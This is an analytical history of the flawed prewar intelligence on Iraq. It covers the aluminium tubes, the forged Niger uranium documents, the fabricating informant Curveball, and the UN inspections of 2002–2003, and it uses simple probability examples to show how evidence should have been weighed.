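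The tight tolerances were weaker evidence of a centrifuge program than they seemed. A centrifuge builder would have had to machine away most of each tube's wall, including surfaces that Iraq was paying to have finished precisely. The Energy Department added that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuge parts, and that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. The price was also weak evidence. The estimate cited "up to" $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube without the tight tolerances.

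A CIA officer suggested a simple check: getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket to see whether the tubes fitted. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also consulted outsiders, but one group of contractors delivered a report supporting that conclusion a day after receiving the material, all of which came from the CIA. The contractors had not spoken to the Energy Department's analysts.

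### How the dissent was outvoted, then dropped

The agencies met in late September 2002 to settle the estimate. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two others that specialise in intercepted communications and satellite images said the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Albright explains that each of roughly ten agencies had one vote, so agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges could outvote those that had built them. The agencies also had a standing committee of nuclear specialists, but nobody asked it to evaluate the tubes.

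Giving specialists more votes might not have been enough. Joe knew about centrifuges, although not aluminium machines of the Zippe type, and the Army's centre was supposed to know about rockets. Yet its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's 81 mm rocket, which the Energy Department had published in a report within the government a year earlier. They said they had never received the report. A review that showed everyone the rocket's measurements would have helped more than changing how votes were counted.

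The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. This evidence was thin. For example, Iraq was said to want a magnet factory staffed by centrifuge veterans, but the staff had worked on calutrons. The department's analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding. So only the State Department's bureau opposed the main conclusion. It found no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to build nuclear weapons, but thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire relevant capabilities.

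The classified estimate recorded both dissents at length. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version, which also appeared in October, omitted the two departments' objections and attributed contested judgements to "most analysts". The public version also left out the table of confidence levels. A reader could have supposed that a few individuals disagreed, when the department with the most expertise in centrifuges had rejected the main evidence.

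Senior officials had already gone further. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "really only suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. The British government was more careful, acknowledging in its dossier of 24 September that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme.

In February 2003 Colin Powell told the Security Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. This fairly described how the agencies had voted, but according to Albright, almost all the centrifuge experts who had examined the case disagreed. Powell did mention that "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" favoured rockets, which some of those experts took as an insult. Albright also describes a table in a CIA briefing, which he reports senior officials had seen, that compared the tubes with Beams and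 Zippe centrifuges but left out the rocket. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration, but officials could not have learned from that table that the rocket was the best match.

### How the IAEA tested the claim

The IAEA had doubted the centrifuge theory since 2001. Once inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they could look for evidence beyond the tubes' measurements. If Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets, the rocket project should have drawings, budgets and a reason for each change in the order. A centrifuge project would need centrifuge designs and other parts. The inspectors examined purchase records and the minutes of Iraqi committees, collected some of these papers during surprise visits, and interviewed the engineer who had set the tolerances. A team of centrifuge manufacturing experts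 from several countries assessed whether Iraq could have used the tubes for enrichment.

The records explained the tolerances. Iraq had no drawings of the Italian rocket, so before 1987 its engineers had measured a few imported ones to copy it. Later committees kept changing the specifications as they tried to fix the copy. The engineer said he wanted to make the rockets more accurate and stop them sticking in their launchers, as one had done in a test before exploding. Rain had corroded many of the older tubes stored outdoors, so the new order called for a protective coating.

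On 7 March 2003, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. He said Iraq probably could not have redesigned them for centrifuges. Inspectors had traced magnets that Iraq had already bought to missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing, but inspectors were still investigating Iraq's ability to make magnets. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

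ElBaradei did not claim to have proved that no such programme existed, and he said inspections would continue. But the inspectors had also found that industrial capacity at most Iraqi sites had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years. This finding was relevant to more than the tubes, because any enrichment programme would have needed skilled staff and working machinery.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons, found that Iraq had been making its own tubes in 2002, and that these did not meet the specifications it was still demanding from foreign suppliers. The outer diameter of the 1980s tubes could vary over a range of 0.4 mm. Iraq cut this to 0.1 mm for the new imports, but then allowed 0.3 mm for the tubes it made itself. Rockets made with the homemade tubes flew successfully in tests, so it remained unclear why Iraq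 had demanded tighter tolerances for the imports.

The CIA was therefore right that the rockets did not need such precise tubes, but it wrongly assumed that Iraq must have had a good technical reason to ask for them. The Survey Group heard that engineers had tightened some specifications to look effective, or because they feared having to pay for rejected parts, motives that nobody could have deduced from the tubes.

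### The Niger documents

The tubes were real, and the dispute was about their purpose, but the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger rested mainly on forged papers. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about the supposed deal. One included what was presented as the exact text of a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. Yellowcake needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, and Iraq already had hundreds of tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, under IAEA inspection. A secret supply would have mattered because Iraq could have used it without the IAEA noticing.

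Vice President Cheney asked the CIA for more information, and in February 2002 it sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to the country. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. But he said an Iraqi delegation had met him in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he had taken to mean yellowcake. Most analysts thought Wilson's report supported the original reports, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell.

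The October 2002 estimate mentioned the alleged deal, though not among its main conclusions, and stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium. The State Department's bureau called the African claims "highly dubious", but in the rush to finish the text, this comment ended up in an annex about the tubes.

On 9 October, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal. The State Department passed them to parts of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that the papers might be fake. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies until several months later, and even then they did not examine them carefully. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Tenet had told Congress and the White House of doubts about the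 uranium reports, but some later intelligence papers left out the State Department's dissent.

President Bush said in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 that the British government had learned that Iraq "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The British had published a similar statement in their September dossier. By citing the dossier, the White House could make the claim without revealing classified American reports. The CIA had still not checked whether the documents were genuine, and nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the sentence. Powell left the claim out of his speech to the Security Council eight days later.

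The United States gave the IAEA copies of the Niger documents on 4 February, and admitted in an accompanying note that it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some details. The IAEA soon recognised the documents as forgeries. It compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong official titles. One document cited an outdated law. Another described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

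On 3 March the IAEA gave American officials its analysis, and four days later ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". He added that there was no sign Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The Iraq Survey Group later found evidence of only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. The offer came from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq appears to have turned it down.

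The discovery that the documents were forged also removed support that had looked independent. The CIA's three reports were all based on them, and in early March the US government learned that France's first assessment was too. The CIA withdrew its reports in early April, after American troops had entered Iraq. In June its analysts told Tenet that, without the documents, they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

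## The informant called Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies' high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons was new in October 2002. They had previously judged only that Iraq could have them. The change came mostly from one Iraqi living in Germany, code-named Curveball, who invented a story that Iraq was making germ weapons in factories mounted on trucks.

### An asylum seeker in Germany

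In November 1999 a chemical engineer from Baghdad flew to Munich on a tourist visa and applied for asylum, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data*. The authorities sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him in 2000 and 2001. He said he had worked on a secret weapons programme from 1995 to 1999 under Rihab Taha, the scientist who had broken down when UNSCOM questioned her. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and described him as a liar and a poor student.

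The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* sets out Curveball's claims. He said Iraq had built seven mobile units, one of them on rails, and that three had begun making biological agents. He said a project to build seed-cleaning plants served as cover. He also said he had helped build a unit at Djerf al Nadaf, a grain-handling site southeast of Baghdad, and had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians.

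Much of the background in Curveball's account was true. Iraq had built ten seed-cleaning plants, and the engineering office responsible for them had also worked on Al Hakam. The Iraq Survey Group established that Curveball had access to both the seed project and the biological programme, so he could name real engineers and describe real buildings.

What he said about the weapons is less clear. He spoke English and Arabic, the Germans recorded his answers in German, and American officers translated them back into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee, which reviewed the prewar intelligence in 2004, that this had caused misunderstandings. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that five senior BND officials said he had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. But the BND had a reputation to protect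 by then, and the WMD Commission records that he claimed to have been present at a production run. The original transcripts might have settled the question, but Germany would not give them to the CIA.

### Why germ factories on trucks seemed likely

The idea of mobile production was older than Curveball's story. In 1987 a senior Iraqi official had suggested it to Taha, who rejected it in favour of the fixed plant that became Al Hakam. In late 1995 two handwritten notes on the letterhead of Iraq's military industries turned up, and they discussed mobile fermentation. UN inspectors had also speculated that mobile laboratories might exist, and the Los Angeles Times (2004) reports that they asked Ahmad Chalabi, an exiled opponent of Saddam Hussein, to help look for intelligence about them. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American specialists had "a built-in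 bias" because they already expected germ weapons programmes to move from large plants to smaller, mobile ones.

The theory also explained why inspectors had found nothing. Iraq had lost its factory at Al Hakam to them in 1996, so if it wanted to keep making germs, it had good reason to put its equipment on wheels. But inspectors would find the fixed factories idle whether Iraq had moved production to trucks or given it up. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA argued of the mobile laboratories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." The WMD Commission comments that the analysts seem never to have considered that there might be nothing to find.

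How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose inspectors checking traffic have a 5 percent chance of finding a germ truck if such trucks exist. Finding none multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.95, which hardly changes them. If the chance is 80 percent, finding none cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were. Searching Iraq's roads was like the 5 percent search. Checking a particular building against a detailed description was closer to the 80 percent search, and Curveball had supplied several such descriptions.

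In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Yet when images showed buildings where he had said they would be, the analysts counted this as corroboration, although they could not see any mobile plants there.

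### A hundred reports from one man

The UN inspectors had left Iraq, so intelligence agencies were desperate for new sources when Curveball appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. But the Germans would not let the Americans question him. They said he refused to talk to Americans, and several times they said he spoke no English.

The BND instead passed its results to the Defense HUMINT Service, a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from human sources. The service sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001, but did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials called it a "conduit" and said that checking the source was the analysts' job.

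The analysts, however, could judge only whether Curveball's story was consistent and technically plausible. They learned that American contractors had replicated the design he described and found that "it works". The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* notes that it is still unclear exactly what this test involved. At most, it showed that Iraq could have built such a truck.

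In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons centre judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units, and the next month's estimate attributed this to multiple sources. The Los Angeles Times points out that the claims grew stronger although Curveball's information had not changed in two years.

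Besides Curveball, the agencies had three informants, who had supplied one report each on mobile facilities:

- **A civil engineer** seeking asylum reported in June 2001 that Iraq had germ factories on trailers. He retracted this in October 2003.
- **A former Iraqi major** said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile research laboratories. He came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, Chalabi's exile group. He passed a lie-detector test, but the officer who questioned him thought somebody had coached him. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator. It did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts were using the report again by July.
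- **Another informant** described fermenters on trucks and railway wagons. The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate this.

Independent informants would have strengthened the case considerably. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-ten chance that the trucks exist, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an informant is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. After reports from four independent informants, the odds become:

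1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

That is a probability of 90 percent. Now suppose all four reports come from the same man. If he invented the story, he will probably keep telling it, so the later reports are about as likely from a liar as from an honest witness:

1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/3

The probability is only 25 percent, and a hundred reports from him would not change it. All these figures are invented. Repeated questioning can still help if it exposes contradictions. DIA analysts noticed inconsistencies in Curveball's reports, but the officer responsible for passing on the reports could not tell the Senate committee whether anyone had raised the inconsistencies with the Germans.

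Each report was a separate document, so a reader could easily mistake them for a growing body of evidence. The WMD Commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefings, where frequent items from one source seemed to confirm each other. Support from allied intelligence services was misleading in a similar way. A CIA memorandum cited several services that considered Curveball credible, but at least one of them was also relying on his reports.

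### The warnings and where they stopped

The WMD Commission and Prados trace a series of warnings about Curveball himself.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet him before the war, a specialist on loan to the CIA, found him hungover and speaking excellent English. | The specialist told CIA officials informally. The analysts knew about the drinking but still trusted the reports. |
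| Early 2001 | The BND said he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. | The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw the messages. Analysts at other agencies did not. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his account. | CIA analysts gave more weight to his technical detail. |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of European operations, that he might be a fabricator, by Drumheller's account. | Drumheller says he informed three CIA offices, but he did not yet know how much depended on Curveball. |
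| December 2002 | Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly checked him. | The official running the meeting deferred to a weapons analyst. |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station reported that the Germans could not verify his information. | CIA leaders still let Powell use it. |
| 4 February 2003 | The specialist who had met him objected by email to the draft of Powell's speech. | The email reached the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq weapons task force. |

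At the December meeting, Henoch argued that Curveball's information had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany and dried up once he had the right to stay. Henoch also argued that the details others had confirmed proved only that Curveball had been to certain places, and that he could have taken some of them from public sources. The weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another informant. An assistant to CIA deputy director John McLaughlin had called the meeting. He regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and his written summary played down Henoch's doubts. He later told the commission that without Curveball there would have been one other human source, "but not much more".

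Henoch says she then went to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her that analysts should make such judgements. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but agreed with the principle. The Pentagon's collectors also agreed, so analysts who had never met Curveball were left to judge his honesty.

The official who replied to the February email expected the war to happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. The official added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone gave one. Drumheller says he also warned Tenet by telephone that night. Tenet agrees that they spoke but denies that Curveball came up. McLaughlin denies Drumheller's claim to have warned him earlier.

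### Powell's speech

Colin Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the agency's leaders told him about the doubts over Curveball. A Pentagon official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings, but did not realise that some of the material came from the major.

On 5 February 2003 Powell (2003) told the Security Council about "biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails" and showed diagrams of them. He described Curveball as an eyewitness and said three other sources, including the major, had corroborated the account. He estimated that Iraq had at least seven factories on perhaps 18 trucks. He said inspectors had taken four years to find out that Iraq was making biological agents, and asked how long they would need to find even one truck.

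Powell combined this with the old gaps in Iraq's accounts and UNSCOM's estimate of how much anthrax Iraq could have made before 1991. He concluded there could be "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons and could quickly make many more. The trucks were his main evidence that Iraq was still producing them.

Iraq's UN ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained that he had been allowed seven minutes to answer Powell's 90-minute speech, and sent the UN a written reply accusing Powell of fabrications and "blatant lies". The story about the trucks was fabricated, but not by Powell. Because Iraq had issued false denials before, this one carried little weight.

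### The warehouse and the trailers

UN inspectors visited Djerf al Nadaf three days after the speech. They found no sign of the doors Curveball had described, and samples from the site showed no trace of germ weapons. On 7 March Hans Blix told the Security Council that inspectors looking for mobile factories had seen food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity.

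After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group visited the warehouse six times. The end walls, where Curveball said trucks had driven in and out, were continuous sheet metal with no sign of removed doors. Two-metre walls outside also blocked the way, and Iraq had built them by 1997, when the mobile unit was supposedly there. At another site on his list, the doorways were too low for the trucks he had described. All of the more than 60 people the group questioned denied that the programme existed. Some were evasive, so their denials proved little on their own, but the physical evidence at the two sites supported the denials.

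For a while, two trailers found in northern Iraq in April and May 2003 seemed to prove Curveball right. A military team thought the first could make small batches of biological agent. In May the CIA and DIA published a paper presenting the trailers as mobile weapons plants. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days, but in June the White House (2003) still called the trailers "almost identical" to what Powell had described. Curveball looked at photographs and said he recognised similar components, which added no independent support.

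Fermentation specialists working for the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Growing a germ weapon requires a tank that keeps other microbes out, but these tanks had no means of sterilisation, no stirrers, no instruments to control the process, and no proper way to fill or empty them. Even a working fermenter of that size would have taken more than a week to produce enough concentrated agent for one missile warhead.

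Samples contained no germ weapons. The first trailer's tank contained aluminium hydroxide, a by-product of making hydrogen from aluminium powder. Iraqi contracts and test records showed that a company in Mosul had built the trailers to fill weather balloons for artillery units of the Republican Guard. The Guard complained that the trailers were too bulky. The company had listed a hydrogen "production station" in its submission for Iraq's December 2002 declaration to UNMOVIC.

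### How the CIA withdrew the story

American analysts who went to Iraq in the summer of 2003 found more problems with Curveball's account. The supposed designers of the mobile factories did not know who he was. His former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. His relatives said he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the fatal accident.

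By the end of October, the analysts investigating Curveball told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that his reporting was "all false". Other analysts and the CIA's managers continued to defend it. Travel records obtained in January 2004 confirmed that he had been outside Iraq, and most of his defenders changed their minds. But managers still hesitated to withdraw his reporting, partly because they feared he would then prove credible in person.

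Germany did not let the CIA question Curveball until March 2004. The interviewers asked how trailers could have gotten past the wall at Djerf al Nadaf, and he had no explanation. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting that May, more than a year after the invasion.

The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum, and found no evidence that Chalabi's group had directed him. In February 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. He may have had both motives, but he stopped providing information once he could stay in Germany, which fits the CIA's explanation better.

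## The inspections of November 2002 to March 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and worked until 17 March 2003, two days before the war began. They had about sixteen weeks to check what the intelligence agencies believed. If the agencies were right, Iraq contained factories, trucks and stockpiles that inspectors could find.

### The powers in resolution 1441

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, then agreed in September 2002 after appeals from Arab states and the UN Secretary-General and pressure from the United States. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

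Several of the new powers dealt with methods Iraq had used against inspectors in the 1990s. Inspectors could now enter the eight presidential sites, which had been under special procedures since 1998, on the same terms as any other site. They could freeze a site by halting all ground and air traffic around it, to prevent Iraq from driving evidence out the back gate as it had at Fallujah in 1991. They could interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, and take the person and their family abroad to do it. Iraq also had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes.

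Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. The Council would then meet to consider what to do. It also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

The Security Council had agreed to hold inspections, but its members disagreed about what the resolution meant and had not settled who would judge the results. France welcomed the removal of any "automaticity" in the use of force. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report a violation. The American representative said that nothing in the resolution prevented a state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing UN resolutions.

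### How the inspectors worked

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which draws on UNMOVIC's 30 May 2003 report to the Security Council. Inspectors had never visited 88 of those sites before. The IAEA's nuclear teams made another 237 inspections. UNMOVIC had only 84 inspectors in Iraq at the end of February.

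The inspectors went to ammunition depots, universities, farms and private houses, always without notice, and worked on Fridays and on Christmas Day. In UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), which covers the period up to 28 February, Blix wrote that Iraq had given prompt access in almost all cases and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any visit in advance.

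At sites known to UNSCOM, the teams recorded what each building now contained and checked the equipment that earlier inspectors had tagged. They took more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. By the end of February they had screened three-quarters of these, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. Iraq at first refused to guarantee the safety of the American U-2 reconnaissance plane, which did not make its first flight for UNMOVIC until 17 February.

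UNMOVIC asked 54 people for private interviews, and only 14 gave them. At first everyone insisted on having an official present. Blix (2003) suggested in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that they may have wanted proof that they had told the inspectors nothing the government would dislike. An engineer with nothing to hide had as much reason to want that protection as one who was lying, so the refusals were weak evidence about Iraq's weapons.

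### Where the tips led

About a dozen governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence. Blix had complained in the autumn that he was getting too little, but by January he was satisfied with the number of sites and complained instead that they were the wrong ones. In a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, he said that inspectors had gone to many places suggested by intelligence agencies and found something in only three cases. None of the three finds was related to weapons of mass destruction.

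Some of these visits were still useful. At certain sites the inspectors found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving such weapons around the country. A satellite image of trucks at a depot was therefore poor evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

In his speech of 5 February, Colin Powell used satellite images to suggest that Iraq had cleaned up sites before inspectors arrived. One of his examples was a munitions depot where analysts had identified decontamination trucks. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, replied that the two images of the depot were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had also declared the depot, so it would have expected an inspection there.

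Other tips were too vague to check. Governments passed on reports of underground weapons plants all over Iraq, including one at a Baghdad hospital. Where a report identified the place, inspectors searched it, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of interest. UNMOVIC admitted that its inspectors could have missed a hidden entrance. It was still working out how to look for the supposed germ trucks, perhaps with movable road checkpoints and helicopters, when the inspections ended. On 7 March Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

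If inspectors find nothing in a building that an informant named, that is stronger evidence that the informant is unreliable than that Iraq has no weapons, because a weapon could still be somewhere else. By March 2003, enough tips had proved wrong to justify re-examining their sources.

### What the inspectors found

On 16 January inspectors at a military store southwest of Baghdad found 12 empty rocket warheads designed to carry chemical agents. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991, but the bunker was fairly new, so somebody must have moved them there in the past few years. Blix told the Council that the find could be an oversight or, with several thousand such rockets unaccounted for, the tip of an iceberg. Inspectors later found two more, and Iraq reported another four. In June Blix said he was a little more inclined to think they were debris from the past.

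The same month, a tip from an intelligence agency led inspectors to a scientist's home, where they found about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium. The discovery at Kamel's farm in 1995 gave inspectors reason to suspect that Iraq was again storing records on private property, and Blix said he doubted that this was an isolated case. Iraq replied that researchers sometimes took work home. The inspectors never found a second collection, which slightly favors Iraq's explanation but does not prove it.

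The clearest violation was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had tested to a range of 183 kilometres, 33 more than Resolution 687 allowed. Iraq had also breached the arms embargo by importing 380 engines from anti-aircraft missiles to power it. Iraq argued that the finished version would stay within the range limit. UNMOVIC consulted experts from six countries, who unanimously concluded that it would not. On 21 February, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles.

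Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 under supervision, according to a joint statement with UNMOVIC published by the IAEA (2003), and about 25 were left. Inspectors also supervised the destruction of two chambers for casting rocket fuel, which UNSCOM had wrecked in the 1990s and Iraq had rebuilt. Blix told the Council that this was the first substantial disarmament in Iraq since the middle of the 1990s. But Iraq had declared the missiles and their test ranges itself, so the inspectors had not uncovered a secret. The dispute was about whether the missiles were legal.

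Iraq claimed that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and in February 2003 it began digging up the destruction site again. Arms Control Today reports that the dig accounted for 104 bombs. UNSCOM had already recovered 24 there, so 29 were still missing. The liquid in two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. This was good evidence that Iraq had told the truth about destroying most of the bombs, but it could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

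The inspectors left with some questions still open. They had seen an undeclared Iraqi drone with a wingspan of more than seven metres but could not finish checking whether it was meant to spread chemical or biological agents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Claims on Iraq WMD Rebutted*, UNMOVIC later concluded that there was "no technical evidence" that Iraq had been developing banned drones.

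### Blix's reports to the Security Council

Blix was at his most critical on 27 January, when he said that Iraq appeared not to have come to a "genuine acceptance" of disarmament, "not even today". He judged that Iraq was cooperating rather well on process, such as giving inspectors access to sites, but badly on substance, which meant handing over banned items or credible evidence that they were gone.

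Blix's main evidence was the declaration Iraq had submitted on 7 December. It ran to about 12,000 pages, but most of it reprinted earlier documents, and it resolved none of the old accounting questions. In 1999 Iraq had given the UN a paper with a table showing that it had imported some 650 kilograms of growth medium, which Blix calculated could produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The new declaration included the same paper without the table and with the pages renumbered, so the omission looked deliberate. Iraq had also named only about 400 people from its past chemical, biological and missile programmes, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500.

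Blix told the Council there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and kept some of it. He later said that this was the only case in which he had come close to asserting that something was left. After going through the evidence with his scientists, he decided that it was not compelling. He refused to presume either that Iraq had banned weapons or that it had none. American officials seized on the report to support their case, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003).

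By 14 February Blix had more to say in Iraq's favour. The inspectors had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, only the empty munitions. Iraq had set up one commission to search for forgotten weapons and another for documents. It had also named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. But its new papers on anthrax and VX contained no new evidence. Blix said the remaining work could still be short if Iraq cooperated fully.

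On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq's efforts had accelerated since the end of January. He said they could be called "active", or even "proactive", but three or four months after the resolution they were hardly the "immediate" cooperation it demanded. Seven people had agreed to private interviews in the past week, compared with three in all the weeks before. He estimated that if Iraq kept this up, the main remaining tasks would "not take years, nor weeks, but months."

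Blix did not get those months, because the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March. In April, in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003), he observed that American patience had seemed to run out at about the time Iraq became more active. He did not suggest that one had caused the other, but thought that if there was a link, Iraq had become more active because it felt that time was running out.

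More time might not have produced a clear answer. Blix thought interviews were the most promising approach, and the inspectors had not yet questioned the people who said they had destroyed the anthrax. But he expected many items would have remained unaccounted for even if Iraq had cooperated more. Governments would then have had to choose between war and continued containment, in which inspectors stay and watch for any attempt to rearm. Blix favoured containment, though he conceded that the Security Council might tire of it and become less vigilant.

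### Why the lack of finds did not persuade Washington and London

The American and British governments had serious arguments. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, passing Al Hakam off as a civilian plant for years, and a few months of visits could easily miss another such plant. Iraq had just had almost four years without inspectors. UNMOVIC acknowledged the danger in its working paper of 6 March, which pointed out that Iraq had once built most of its main chemical weapons complex in about three years and Al Hakam in two.

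They could also argue that finding weapons was not the inspectors' job. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to disclose everything, and Blix had told the Council that Iraq had not done so. He agreed that it was "not enough to open doors". On this view, it did not matter that 731 inspections had produced no major find, because Iraq had already failed to make the required disclosure when it submitted 12,000 pages that contained almost nothing new about its weapons.

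Another problem was that Iraq cooperated under threat. UNMOVIC attributed its easy access partly to "strong outside pressure", and Blix assumed that this pressure would continue when he estimated that the remaining work would take months. To maintain it, the United States would have had to keep an invasion force in the Gulf while inspectors dug up bombs and interviewed retired scientists.

These arguments make a good case that Iraq breached the resolution, but they are much weaker evidence that it had weapons. The missing table and the smuggled engines broke the rules on declarations and imports, but a government can break those rules without having a stockpile. Without records, Iraq could not have proved that it had destroyed its weapons. Blix admitted that proving it "may not be easy" but insisted that it was Iraq's task. Iraq offered to test the soil where it said it had poured away anthrax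 and an ingredient of VX. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure the quantities after so many years, and even a perfect measurement would not have shown how much Iraq had made.

The governments' remaining argument was that Iraq had hidden everything too well for inspectors to find.

### How much should finding nothing count?

Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that Iraq has active weapons programmes. Suppose also that a round of inspections would find nothing 30 percent of the time if the programmes exist, and 98 percent of the time if they do not. The other 2 percent allows for false alarms, such as an inspector mistaking brewery equipment for a weapons plant.

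The official starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the programmes exist. A round that finds nothing multiplies those odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.306:

9 × 0.306 ≈ 2.76

Odds of 2.76 to 1 are a probability of about 73 percent. Further rounds reduce that probability in the same way, unless the official assumes that Iraq's concealment is perfect. Then inspectors will find nothing 98 percent of the time whether or not the programmes exist, so each round leaves the odds unchanged.

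| Rounds that find nothing | Belief if inspectors usually find programmes that exist | Belief if concealment is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 46% | 90% |
| 3 | 21% | 90% |

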